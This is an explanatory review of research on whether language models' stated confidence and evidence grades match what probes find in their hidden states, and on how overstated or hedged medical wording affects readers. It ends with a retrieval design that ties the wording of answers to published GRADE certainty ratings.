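The test would need only 400 independent pairs of claims to measure how often a method ranks the claim with stronger evidence first, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

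## Why might a model fail to state what its hidden states reveal?

Tayebi Arasteh's labels are too weak to show that his models had an internal grade they didn't state. If a better test did find such a grade, researchers would still have to explain why the models didn't state it. Most of the relevant work concerns models' confidence in their own answers. The labels in that work are much better, because researchers can use an answer key to check whether "Hartford" is the capital of Connecticut.

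Findings about a model's confidence apply only partly to its evidence grades, because a model can be justifiably confident in its description of a weak trial.

### Four ways to measure confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. For example, after a model answers "Hartford", a researcher asks how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The number the model writes is its stated confidence.

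Researchers can score an answer from its token probabilities without asking the model a second question. A model computes a probability for each token it writes, and *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages these over the answer. If "Hartford" takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Researchers can also ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and measure agreement. If eight of the ten answers are "Hartford", the agreement is 80%. A third method is to train a probe on the hidden states of many answers that researchers have marked right or wrong.

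*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, tested two ways for a model to assess its own knowledge. In one, a model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, and its score was the probability it gave to "true". In the other, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format, but the trained predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. Dependence on format and poor calibration on new tasks both recur in later work.

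Word probabilities and agreement between repeated answers are of little use for grading evidence. A model summarising the 80-patient trial could give the word "halves" a probability of 0.99 just because the abstract uses it, and a model that answers "low" ten times in a row may just favour that word. A stated grade and a probe trained on experts' grades at least concern the strength of the evidence.

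A model's stated confidence often disagrees with probes of its hidden states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On the same questions, probes had an AUROC of roughly 60% to 80%. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested, with an AUROC 9 to 15 points higher on factual recall and logical reasoning.

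A probe can also be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without holding any extra information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 9.3 points for a forecasting model's stated confidence and 4.4 for a probe. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Forecasts that the model stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. Higher stated confidence still went with higher accuracy, so replacing "93%" with "70%" and "75%" with "44%" would remove much of the error without a probe. This correction wouldn't work for the stated grades in Tayebi Arasteh's study, because their order had almost no relation to the labels.

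A model's hidden states may sometimes reveal little. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), hidden states predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of only 59%, compared with 62% for calibrated token probabilities.

### Knowledge of errors, or recall?

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for hidden knowledge in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten sets of questions and trained probes to detect wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs for one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

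| Method | Trivia | Common-sense reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from token probabilities | 75% | 59% | 71% |
| Asking whether the answer is true (best version) | 74% | 45% | 60% |
| Probe at the last token | 71% | 82% | 74% |
| Probe at the answer itself | 85% | 92% | 92% |

The probe worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Tayebi Arasteh read only the last token of each claim, so he could have missed a signal in an earlier token, although a bare claim has no answer token.

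Orgad and colleagues then had the models answer each question 30 times and let the probe choose among the answers. This hardly helped when a model usually answered correctly, but sometimes raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points when it usually answered wrongly or gave many different answers. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one. This conclusion may not hold for models trained to reason at length. On factual questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a reasoning model's probe was well calibrated but poor at selecting answers.

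Orgad and colleagues' probes also transferred poorly to new tasks, as Tayebi Arasteh's did to new grading systems. Because a signal can reverse between tasks, Orgad's team counted an AUROC of 40% as 60%, so no score could fall below 50%. Even so, the probes rarely beat token probabilities on new tasks. The exceptions mostly involved pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

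Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something it learned, true or not. They asked two models to complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they stopped later tokens from drawing on the subject's name through the model's attention mechanism. If this changed the model's prediction more than it did on average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that it came from something the model had linked with that subject. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

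| Answer | Example | Number | Probe's AUROC against correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Barack Obama studied in Chicago | 3,506 | |
| Associated error | Barack Obama was born in Chicago | 1,406 | 69% |
| Unassociated error | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland | 7,381 | 93% |

The probe easily caught guesses about an unfamiliar name but often missed errors based on a familiar link. Part of that difference comes from how the errors were sorted, because the second group was selected for resembling correct answers on an internal measure. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results, and they got the same pattern when they corrupted other hidden states. An AUROC of 69% is also above the 50% expected by chance, so the hidden states may contain some information about truth.

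The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise kinds of error. The probes' AUROC was 84% to 90% for identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 59% to 67% for questions on which a model kept repeating the same wrong answer. In both studies, then, hidden states revealed scattered guessing much more clearly than a consistent mistake.

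A probe would give unreliable evidence grades if it detected how easily a model recalls a claim. Doctors wrote a great deal about off-pump bypass surgery and compression stockings before trials overturned them, so a model could recall claims about either easily. The probe would then rate those claims above a well-supported finding about a rare disease. Researchers could check for this by pairing famous treatments that have weak evidence with obscure ones that have strong evidence.

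### The prompt may not elicit the grade

Stated confidence depends on how researchers ask for it, yet *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks use a single prompt template. Some models also barely follow the prompt's instructions. For SmolVLM, a small model that reads images, the best of three templates produced a readable confidence score on only one of five trial questions.

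Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the relation between stated confidence and accuracy in a model's hidden states depended on what the prompt requested. They compared the direction that separates high from low stated confidence with the direction that separates high from low accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating and −0.63 when it also asked for a solution.

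They attribute the reversal to reasoning, which they think "contaminates" the rating. But their second prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal therefore seems to come from what the prompt asked for. It needn't conflict with work cited in *When Words Fall Short* (2026) that found that writing out reasoning can improve stated confidence.

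Tayebi Arasteh tried only two prompts. Researchers could test whether better prompts would close the gap between stated and internal grades by writing 20 that vary the definitions of the grades, the order of the options and whether the model reasons first. They would choose the best prompt on one set of claims and score it on another. If its rank correlation came close to the probe's, the gap was due to the original prompts.

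### Training may reward assured wording

Developers usually train a model first to predict text and then to follow instructions, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Miao and Ungar cite earlier findings that this second stage raises stated confidence. In their own data, the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of about 88%, while the base versions averaged between 45% and 67% across four sets of questions. Mistral-7B showed no such rise.

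The baseline figures are questionable, though. Without intervention, Llama's average on one set is 48.5% in one of the paper's tables and 18.7% in another, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Rewards for correct answers can also encourage overconfidence. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, a model that earns a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one does best by guessing when it is uncertain, because admitting doubt earns it nothing.

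This explanation fits a model that grades everything too generously, but it doesn't easily account for grades in the wrong order. Models also don't always use assured wording. GPT-6 Astra softened more than a third of the claims it edited for peer review.

All 22 of Tayebi Arasteh's models were instruction-tuned, so his results can't separate the effects of the two stages. Running the base versions on the same claims, with the same worked examples, would be an easy first test. A stronger experiment would train two copies of one base model that differ only in whether the reward favours assured wording. If that preference is responsible, the copy trained without it should give grades that follow the evidence better.

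### The model may be unable to report on its own states

A hidden state is available to the model's later layers, but the model may not be able to describe it in words. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested for self-knowledge by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which questions each of them would get right. Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did. When the researchers withheld the answers so that the stronger model couldn't check them, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself.

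Other results suggest that stated confidence does draw on something internal. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, blocked and swapped hidden states to trace the source of a model's confidence rating. They found that the model gathers information from its answer, stores it at the next token and retrieves it when it writes the rating. This stored information explains a substantial part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't. But drawing on internal information doesn't necessarily make the rating accurate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how well stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct and whether the model would later decline to answer, and concluded that it reflects commitment more than correctness.

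Miao and Ungar call the gap a "readout failure", in which the model has accurate information about its own accuracy but doesn't use it in its statements. They base this partly on the probe directions for accuracy and stated confidence, which are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. They also found that sets of ten directions for each property were almost as far apart as random sets.

Two properties can still be related when their probes' directions are perpendicular. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in a hidden state and another reads only the second. Their directions are at right angles, but if the two numbers always rise and fall together, the probes will agree on every question. The researchers also trained their two probes on hidden states from different prompts, which could separate the directions further.

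Their steering experiment is more informative. They calculated the average difference between hidden states that came with high and low stated confidence, and added this direction as the model wrote its rating. On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B's average rating rose from 23% when they subtracted a large multiple of the direction to 99% when they added one. Tayebi Arasteh's grade direction had no such effect on how certain his models sounded. However, he built it to predict the labels, while theirs came from differences in what models stated, and a direction that predicts a property well may not change what a model writes.

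Miao and Ungar then used a probe to predict the model's accuracy on each question and chose the push that would make the model state that number. This reduced Mistral's calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 points. The correction is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can report on itself, because the probe supplied the number. The same procedure could make a model state a grade calculated from word counts.

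Researchers could test self-report directly by training a model to state the grade that a probe reads from its own hidden states. Separately, they could train it on the same claims to state the grade read from another model's hidden states. If the model learned its own grades no better than the other model's, it would probably be inferring its own grades from the text.

### The model may default to a favourite label

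A model can process two claims differently and still write the same word for both. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that stated confidence, at least in the models and task it studied, separates outputs that look plausible from those that don't, with little gradation. Many of the models in Tayebi Arasteh's study also seemed to default to one grade, which changed with the prompt.

The probabilities behind the word can reveal what the default hides. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to two claims:

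| Claim | High | Moderate | Low | Very low | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five large trials | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 3.2 |
| One small trial | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 2.8 |

A model can write "moderate" for two claims of different strength even when its expected grade, calculated from the probabilities of the four labels with "high" as 4 and "very low" as 1, puts them in the right order. Tayebi Arasteh ranked claims by expected grade for the probe but by the written word alone for the stated grade, so his comparison gave the probe a finer scale. Recalculating the stated grades from their probabilities would need no new claims or training. If the ranking improved sharply, the model's preference for one label was hiding usable information. Replacing the four words with randomly assigned letters would show whether the models favour the words themselves.

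### The model may never use what the probe finds

The remaining possibility is that the hidden states contain the information but the model does not use it to answer. Hidden states contain traces of spelling, length and topic because the model has just read the text, and a probe can combine these into a score that the model never computes. This best explains most of the gap in evidence grades, since word counts matched the labels better than hidden states did and steering along the grade direction had no consistent effect.

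*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a parallel finding about confidence. Stated confidence and token probabilities both seemed to come from a richer internal signal, and a model's decision to abstain from answering followed that signal. Any further information about correctness in the hidden states predicted abstention at about chance (AUROC 51%).

Researchers could test whether a model uses the part of its hidden state from which a probe reads the evidence grade. They would use two texts about drug X that differ only in whether the doctors who counted strokes knew who was taking it. They would copy that part of the hidden state from one text into the other, then ask the model for the grade. If the stated grade changed to match the copied part, the model was using it. Copying a random part of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes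 the grade. The test would also need to copy along a direction built from the model's own stated grades, to check that the method can change the answer at all.

### Can training improve stated confidence?

Several teams have tried to correct the incentive to guess by rewarding accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward:

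R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. If the reward depended only on correctness, the average would be 0.70 in both cases.

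A logarithmic penalty, like a squared one, favours honest confidence, but it has no upper limit, so a model can score better by giving an answer it knows is wrong. If its best answer has a 30% chance of being right, answering honestly scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero scores about 0. Under the squared penalty, the honest answer scores 0.09 and the wrong one 0. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward but applies it only to the confidence stated for an answer the model has already given, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer.

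These results describe the best response to a reward, but training may not reach it. *SanSi* (2026) compared a reward of the squared kind with ordinary supervised training in a model that chooses among set options. Calibration error was lower with the reward in all three runs, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and accuracy was about the same. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a less direct approach, which was to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how well its repeated answers agreed. The planned version didn't work. A later version did, but the researchers devised it after seeing the failure, so it needs a fresh test.

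Training can also fail on errors that hidden states don't reveal. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Researchers have begun to use such rewards for medical diagnosis. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model with large rewards for confident correct diagnoses and large penalties for confident wrong ones. *CARE* (2026) does something similar for questions about medical images, but it adjusts the confidence calculated from the model's predictions, so a user might never see the improvement in the model's wording.

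Neither reward would teach a model to grade evidence, because both depend only on whether the model's own answer is right. Evidence grades are also harder to reward than diagnoses, which are either right or wrong. No single patient's outcome can show that "low certainty" was the correct grade, so the reward would have to rely on experts' grades. If developers used the labels in Tayebi Arasteh's corpus instead, they would reward a model for repeating the mapping's mistakes.

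## What do clinicians and patients do with a misstated strength of evidence?

Tests of models' summaries, such as Peters and Chin-Yee's, show that models often make findings sound broader or firmer than the research justifies. This harms a patient only if a reader believes the overstated version and makes a different decision because of it, and that decision leaves the patient worse off.

Suppose a doctor has a patient on an established drug that prevents second strokes. She asks a chatbot about drug X, whose only support is the 80-patient trial, and reads "Drug X halves the risk". She takes this as settled and switches the patient. If drug X doesn't work, the patient may have a stroke that the old drug would have prevented. The doctor might instead look up the trial and keep the old drug. She might also have switched anyway after reading the trial's abstract, or drug X might work.

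Only some overstated answers lead to harm, so we can't infer much about the amount of harm from how often answers are overstated. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1,000 doctors read an overstated answer, perhaps 300 believe it, 30 change a treatment, and three patients do worse. Researchers have measured belief fairly well and decisions in a few artificial settings, but none of the experiments in this section followed patients.

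Many clinicians now read such answers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* reports that 915,000 US clinicians, including more than 690,000 physicians, were using the medical search engine and chatbot OpenEvidence as of July 2026. These figures count people whose licences the company had verified, so they don't show how often anyone asks a question or how often an answer changes a treatment.

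### What firm wording does to belief

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how wording affects the way people read a finding. In the study, 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 experts, mostly in psychology and biomedicine, each rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles.

Every conclusion had three versions. The generic version was a broad claim in the present tense, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The second put the claim in the past tense, and the third hedged it with "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants saw one randomly chosen version of each conclusion and rated on five-point scales how widely it applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

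The table shows how the ratings differed from those for the generic version. The averages also include 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Wording | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

When a model changes "reduced" to "reduces", readers tend to think the finding covers more people, but they find it very slightly less credible. The effect is real but not large, a third of a point on a five-point scale, and it concerns scope more than certainty. This helps in interpreting the 2025 summary tests, in which most of the errors were changes of tense.

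Laypeople read the generic claims more broadly than psychologists did (by 0.32 points) and more broadly than biomedical researchers did (by 0.48 points). When a claim moved from the generic form to the more careful past tense, psychologists also lowered their ratings of its scope by about half a point more than laypeople did. A model that keeps the past tense may therefore help laypeople the least, even though they need the most help judging scope.

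The two models rated generic claims as broader and more credible than laypeople did, with ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings more than a point higher. When asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its answers, while only 6% of people did, and 64% of people preferred "this study suggests". A model's survey choices may be a poor guide to how it writes, because DeepSeek also mostly chose "this study suggests", yet an earlier version of it was one of the models that overgeneralised in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests.

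Participants' ratings may also differ from their beliefs. Someone who says that "statins reduce the risk" applies to all people may be describing what the sentence claims without accepting it. Peters and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because wording moved the scope and credibility ratings in different directions, but they agree that their questions didn't separate understanding a claim from accepting it. Participants also didn't have to make any decisions based on the claims.

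### Readers can't tell how sure a model is

The text of a model's answer gives readers little help in deciding whether to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers separately calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw.

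The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, using either the model's confidence or the readers' estimates.

| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 78% | 59% |

Readers did only a little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

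Steyvers and colleagues then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed these phrases closely. To estimate the effect of matching the phrases to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

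But the readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They went along with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. They could learn from the wording that an answer was doubtful, but most had no independent knowledge to correct it with. A cardiologist reading about statins does have such knowledge, so specialists may do better than these readers did.

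All of this concerns a model's confidence in its own answer. A reader could easily take "I am sure" in an answer about the 80-patient trial to mean that drug X works. But Steyvers and colleagues used questions with known answers, so their experiments can't show how often people make that mistake.

### Do expressed doubts change decisions?

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) studies something closer to a medical decision. In this preregistered experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group got no AI answers. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose these answers so that four were right and four were wrong.

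For one of those groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers attached these phrases at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
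|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Half with "I'm not sure" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Half with "There is uncertainty" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

The last column is the best evidence here that a firm but wrong answer can change what people decide. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers were right about half as often as people who worked alone. Adding "I'm not sure" to the answers reversed a little under half of that drop in accuracy. People working alone also did best overall, but only because the researchers had picked an AI that was wrong half the time.

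The personal phrase, "I'm not sure," significantly raised overall accuracy, but the impersonal phrase did not. This matters for evidence grades because a sentence such as "the evidence is uncertain" is impersonal. People who read the impersonal phrase more often attributed the doubt to conflicting information or a hard question, while those who read the personal one more often attributed it to the AI.

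A later experiment found no benefit from showing uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight questions of the same kind, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words highlighted in red. Accuracy was 66% in the first group and 62% to 65% in the others, and the differences were not significant.

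The displays did change behaviour, though not always usefully. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw the diagram clicked on a source link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and they also ran fewer web searches. They may have felt that the diagram made checking unnecessary. An evidence grade printed beside an answer could have the same effect, which would do harm only if the grade were wrong.

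The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which result is more typical. *I'm Not Sure, But…* put a short phrase at the start of an answer, where readers could hardly miss it. Villavicencio and colleagues used graphics and took the scores from GPT-4o mini, which may have assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Each of their displays also calculated uncertainty differently, so their experiment can't separate the effect of finer detail from that of the format.

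### Doctors given a model's advice

Doctors know more than these participants, but an AI can still sway them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI's suggestion noticeably more if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Laypeople did the same, but the researchers were surprised to see the pattern so clearly in experienced clinicians.

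Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this kind of deference in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The lights were based on ratings from three other models.

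Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Labels on a model's advice can therefore change how physicians reason, even when the model is recent and the physicians know its weaknesses. The trial can't show how much the planted errors harmed the physicians' reasoning, because no group received error-free advice. It also can't show whether the lights or the benchmark figure raised the scores.

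Both of these concern wrong advice. Overstated evidence is harder to detect. "Drug X halves the risk" is a correct report of what the trial found, so a physician who compared the sentence with the abstract would find no mistake.

### What clinicians do with weak evidence

*I'm Not Sure, But…* and the other experiments with models tested confidence in an answer. An older trial, *Do clinicians want recommendations?* (2018), tested how clinicians respond to the strength of evidence itself. Researchers gave clinicians in 10 countries invented or typical clinical scenarios with evidence of low or very low certainty. They randomly assigned them to scenarios with either strong or weak GRADE recommendations. Within each group, some clinicians saw the recommendation with a summary of the evidence, and others saw only the summary.

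Fewer than half of the participants correctly interpreted the information in the summaries, such as the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. The participants were practising clinicians at educational sessions, so they were probably at least as interested in evidence as their colleagues. Doctors may therefore misunderstand a grade even when it is correct.

Adding the recommendation to the evidence summary led clinicians to intend a more appropriate course of action in two scenarios with strong recommendations. Most clinicians preferred to have the recommendation with the evidence (86% in the strong-recommendation group and 81% in the weak-recommendation group). The researchers concluded that evidence summaries alone weren't enough to affect what clinicians would do.

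If clinicians act on the advice more than on the evidence, turning a weak recommendation into "should" may do more damage than leaving out a grade. GPT-5.2 was too firm on two-thirds of the weak recommendations in Maida and colleagues' test. The 2018 trial suggests that a small "low certainty" label under a firm instruction might do little to correct it. The trial doesn't prove that such an answer would change treatment, because its recommendations were genuine and it recorded only clinicians' intentions.

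OpenEvidence's new EvidenceGrade feature grades its answers from A to D, or marks them U if it can't assign a grade. According to Fierce Healthcare, an answer can get an A based on randomised trials, rigorous reviews or well-run prospective studies, but also on "current evidence-based guidelines with strong recommendations". If the software applies that last criterion literally, oseltamivir for avian influenza could earn an A despite the indirect evidence behind it. A doctor would then see weak evidence given the highest grade by a feature that looks like a safeguard.

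### When caution does the damage

Understating the evidence can also put readers off a treatment that works. Suppose a model has the results of the five large trials of drug X, which found 10 fewer strokes a year per 100 patients, but writes only that the drug "may help". If 100 patients wait a year because of that sentence, about 10 will have a stroke that the drug would have prevented.

Several experiments have measured whether readers notice hedges. In *Generics in science communication*, participants found hedged conclusions less credible than either of the other versions. Many thought "might" was too vague to be informative, and one wrote that a conclusion with "might" in it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". They viewed "this study suggests" much more favorably, which is also a hedge but tells the reader where the claim comes from.

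The results of *I'm Not Sure, But…* allow a rough estimate of how indiscriminate hedging would affect people's accuracy. In the group that saw the hedge "There is uncertainty", hedging lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI's answer was correct (from 94.8% to 83.1%) and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI's answer was wrong (from 32.8% to 48.0%).

If an AI is right with probability r and hedges every answer, the average change in readers' accuracy is:

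15.2 × (1 − r) − 11.7 × r

Hedging every answer has no net effect on readers' accuracy when r, the share of answers the AI gets right, is about 0.57. It helps a little if the AI is right half the time, as in the experiment, but lowers readers' accuracy by about nine points if the AI is right 90% of the time. The same calculation for "I'm not sure" gives a break-even point of around 0.7 and a loss of about two points at 90%.

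These figures are rough estimates. The breakdown by correct and wrong answers was exploratory, and people who saw a hedge on every answer might soon stop noticing it. The figures also concern an AI's errors, not weak evidence. Still, a blanket warning seems to do more harm the more often the unhedged answer would have been correct. People who saw "I'm not sure" also reported less willingness to use the AI again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges), which is desirable only if the tool is bad.

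This problem may matter more with newer models. If GPT-6 Astra softened well-supported medical findings as often as it softened claims in the peer-review editing test, readers could lose confidence in treatments that deserve it. An editing test can't show whether that has delayed anyone's care.

### From decisions to patients

Acting on weak evidence can hurt people, as medical reversals that didn't involve language models have shown. For instance, doctors had put too much trust in compression stockings for stroke patients. Patients who wore them had more adverse events and about as many blood clots as those who didn't.

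The harm from a model's wording is inferred from four separate pieces of evidence: models overstate findings, wording affects how people read them, firm wrong answers change people's choices in experiments, and some treatments with weak support turn out to be harmful. Each piece is reasonably well supported, but they come from different people doing different tasks. The laypeople in these experiments answered questions about other people's illnesses for a small payment. Someone deciding about their own chemotherapy might check far more carefully, or be too frightened to check at all.

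Individual cases would rarely show whether a misstatement of the evidence harmed a patient. A medical record shows which drug a doctor prescribed, but not usually what she read beforehand or what she would have prescribed otherwise. Even a complete record of the conversation wouldn't show whether the misstatement caused the outcome. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who go without drug X because a chatbot understated the evidence for it, 20 have a stroke within a year. The drug would have prevented 10 of those strokes, but no one can tell which 10.

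## What could make stated strength follow the evidence?

A model writing about a drug needs the right grade for the evidence, and its final sentence has to reflect that grade. The remedies differ mainly in where the grade comes from.

| Remedy | Source of the grade | If no expert has graded the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for calibrated wording | Whatever the model has learned or can look up | The model may invent a grade |
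| Retrieval | A published review or guideline | There is nothing to copy |
| Separate grader | Software that rates the studies it finds | The software still gives a grade, which is hard to check |
| Flag for weak claims | A classifier trained on earlier grades | The classifier still gives a score, mostly from the wording |

### Asking for calibrated wording

Prompting can only get the model to use a grade that it has already learned or can find. But in Maida and colleagues' test, asking GPT-5.2 to consider the guideline's grades was enough to correct most of its unsuitable wording.

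Every case in that test came from a guideline with printed grades. Prompts failed on Tayebi Arasteh's bare claims, most of which no panel had graded. Prompting therefore seems more promising when a published grade exists, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and scoring.

When no published grade exists, the model may call the evidence for a famous treatment strong because the treatment appears so often in its training data, or it may hedge everything. A better prompt would ask the model to name the review or guideline that supplied the grade, and to write "no published grade found" if it can't. The model could still name the wrong source, but a reader could check it.

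Training a model to state its confidence accurately doesn't solve this problem, because developers would still need expert grades to reward.

### Retrieving a published grade

In a retrieval system, software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model before it answers. If one of them is a systematic review with a GRADE table, the software can copy the grade into a field that the model can't edit. It can then use a fixed rule to choose the verb that matches the grade. This protects the grade from the paraphrasing errors that Belem and colleagues measured.

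Developers have a growing supply of graded evidence for their models to retrieve. Cochrane announced that its publishing partner, Wiley, will license the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews to OpenEvidence. ACP and OpenEvidence (2026) announced a similar agreement covering the American College of Physicians' clinical guidance and its journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

A model with access to a review can still report it incorrectly. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They tested whether the references existed and examined their characteristics, but didn't test whether they supported the claims. The results are therefore reassuring about the search, but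 an answer could still cite a real paper and change its "may" to "does".

### From a GRADE table to a sentence

Suppose a doctor asks, "Does drug X help people who have had a stroke?" A review has combined the five large trials and published this invented table, with results per 1,000 people over one year:

| Outcome | Placebo | Drug X | Difference (95% interval) | Reviewers' view of the size | Certainty |
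|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second stroke | 200 | 100 | 100 fewer (110 fewer to 90 fewer) | Important | High |
| Death | 40 | 36 | 4 fewer (9 fewer to 1 more) | Small | Moderate |
| Major bleeding | 10 | 13 | 3 more (2 fewer to 8 more) | Small | Low |

The system could produce an answer in five steps.

1. **Complete the question.** "Help" doesn't name an outcome, and the doctor hasn't given a comparison. The system searches for adults with a previous stroke, drug X, any comparison, and the outcomes that matter to patients.
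2. **Check the match.** The table compares drug X with a placebo. If the doctor's patient already takes an established drug, the table doesn't show which drug is better, and the answer has to mention that.
3. **Copy the rows.** The software stores each outcome with its numbers, size, certainty and source. It keeps all three rows, because the benefit alone would give a misleading picture.
4. **Choose the verbs.** GRADE's standard wording turns "high" and "important" into "reduces", and "moderate" and "small" into "probably reduces slightly". For the extra bleeding, "low" and "small" become "may increase slightly".
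5. **Check the answer.** A program compares every number and verb in the draft with the stored row and rejects the draft if they differ.

The doctor would then read: "Compared with a placebo, drug X reduces the risk of a second stroke within a year from 20 to 10 in 100 people (high certainty). It probably reduces deaths slightly (moderate certainty) and may slightly increase major bleeding (low certainty)."

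A model summarising the table freely might write, "Drug X halves the risk of stroke and is generally safe." The claim about stroke is correct, but the claim about safety turns low-certainty evidence of a possible harm into reassurance that no row in the table supports.

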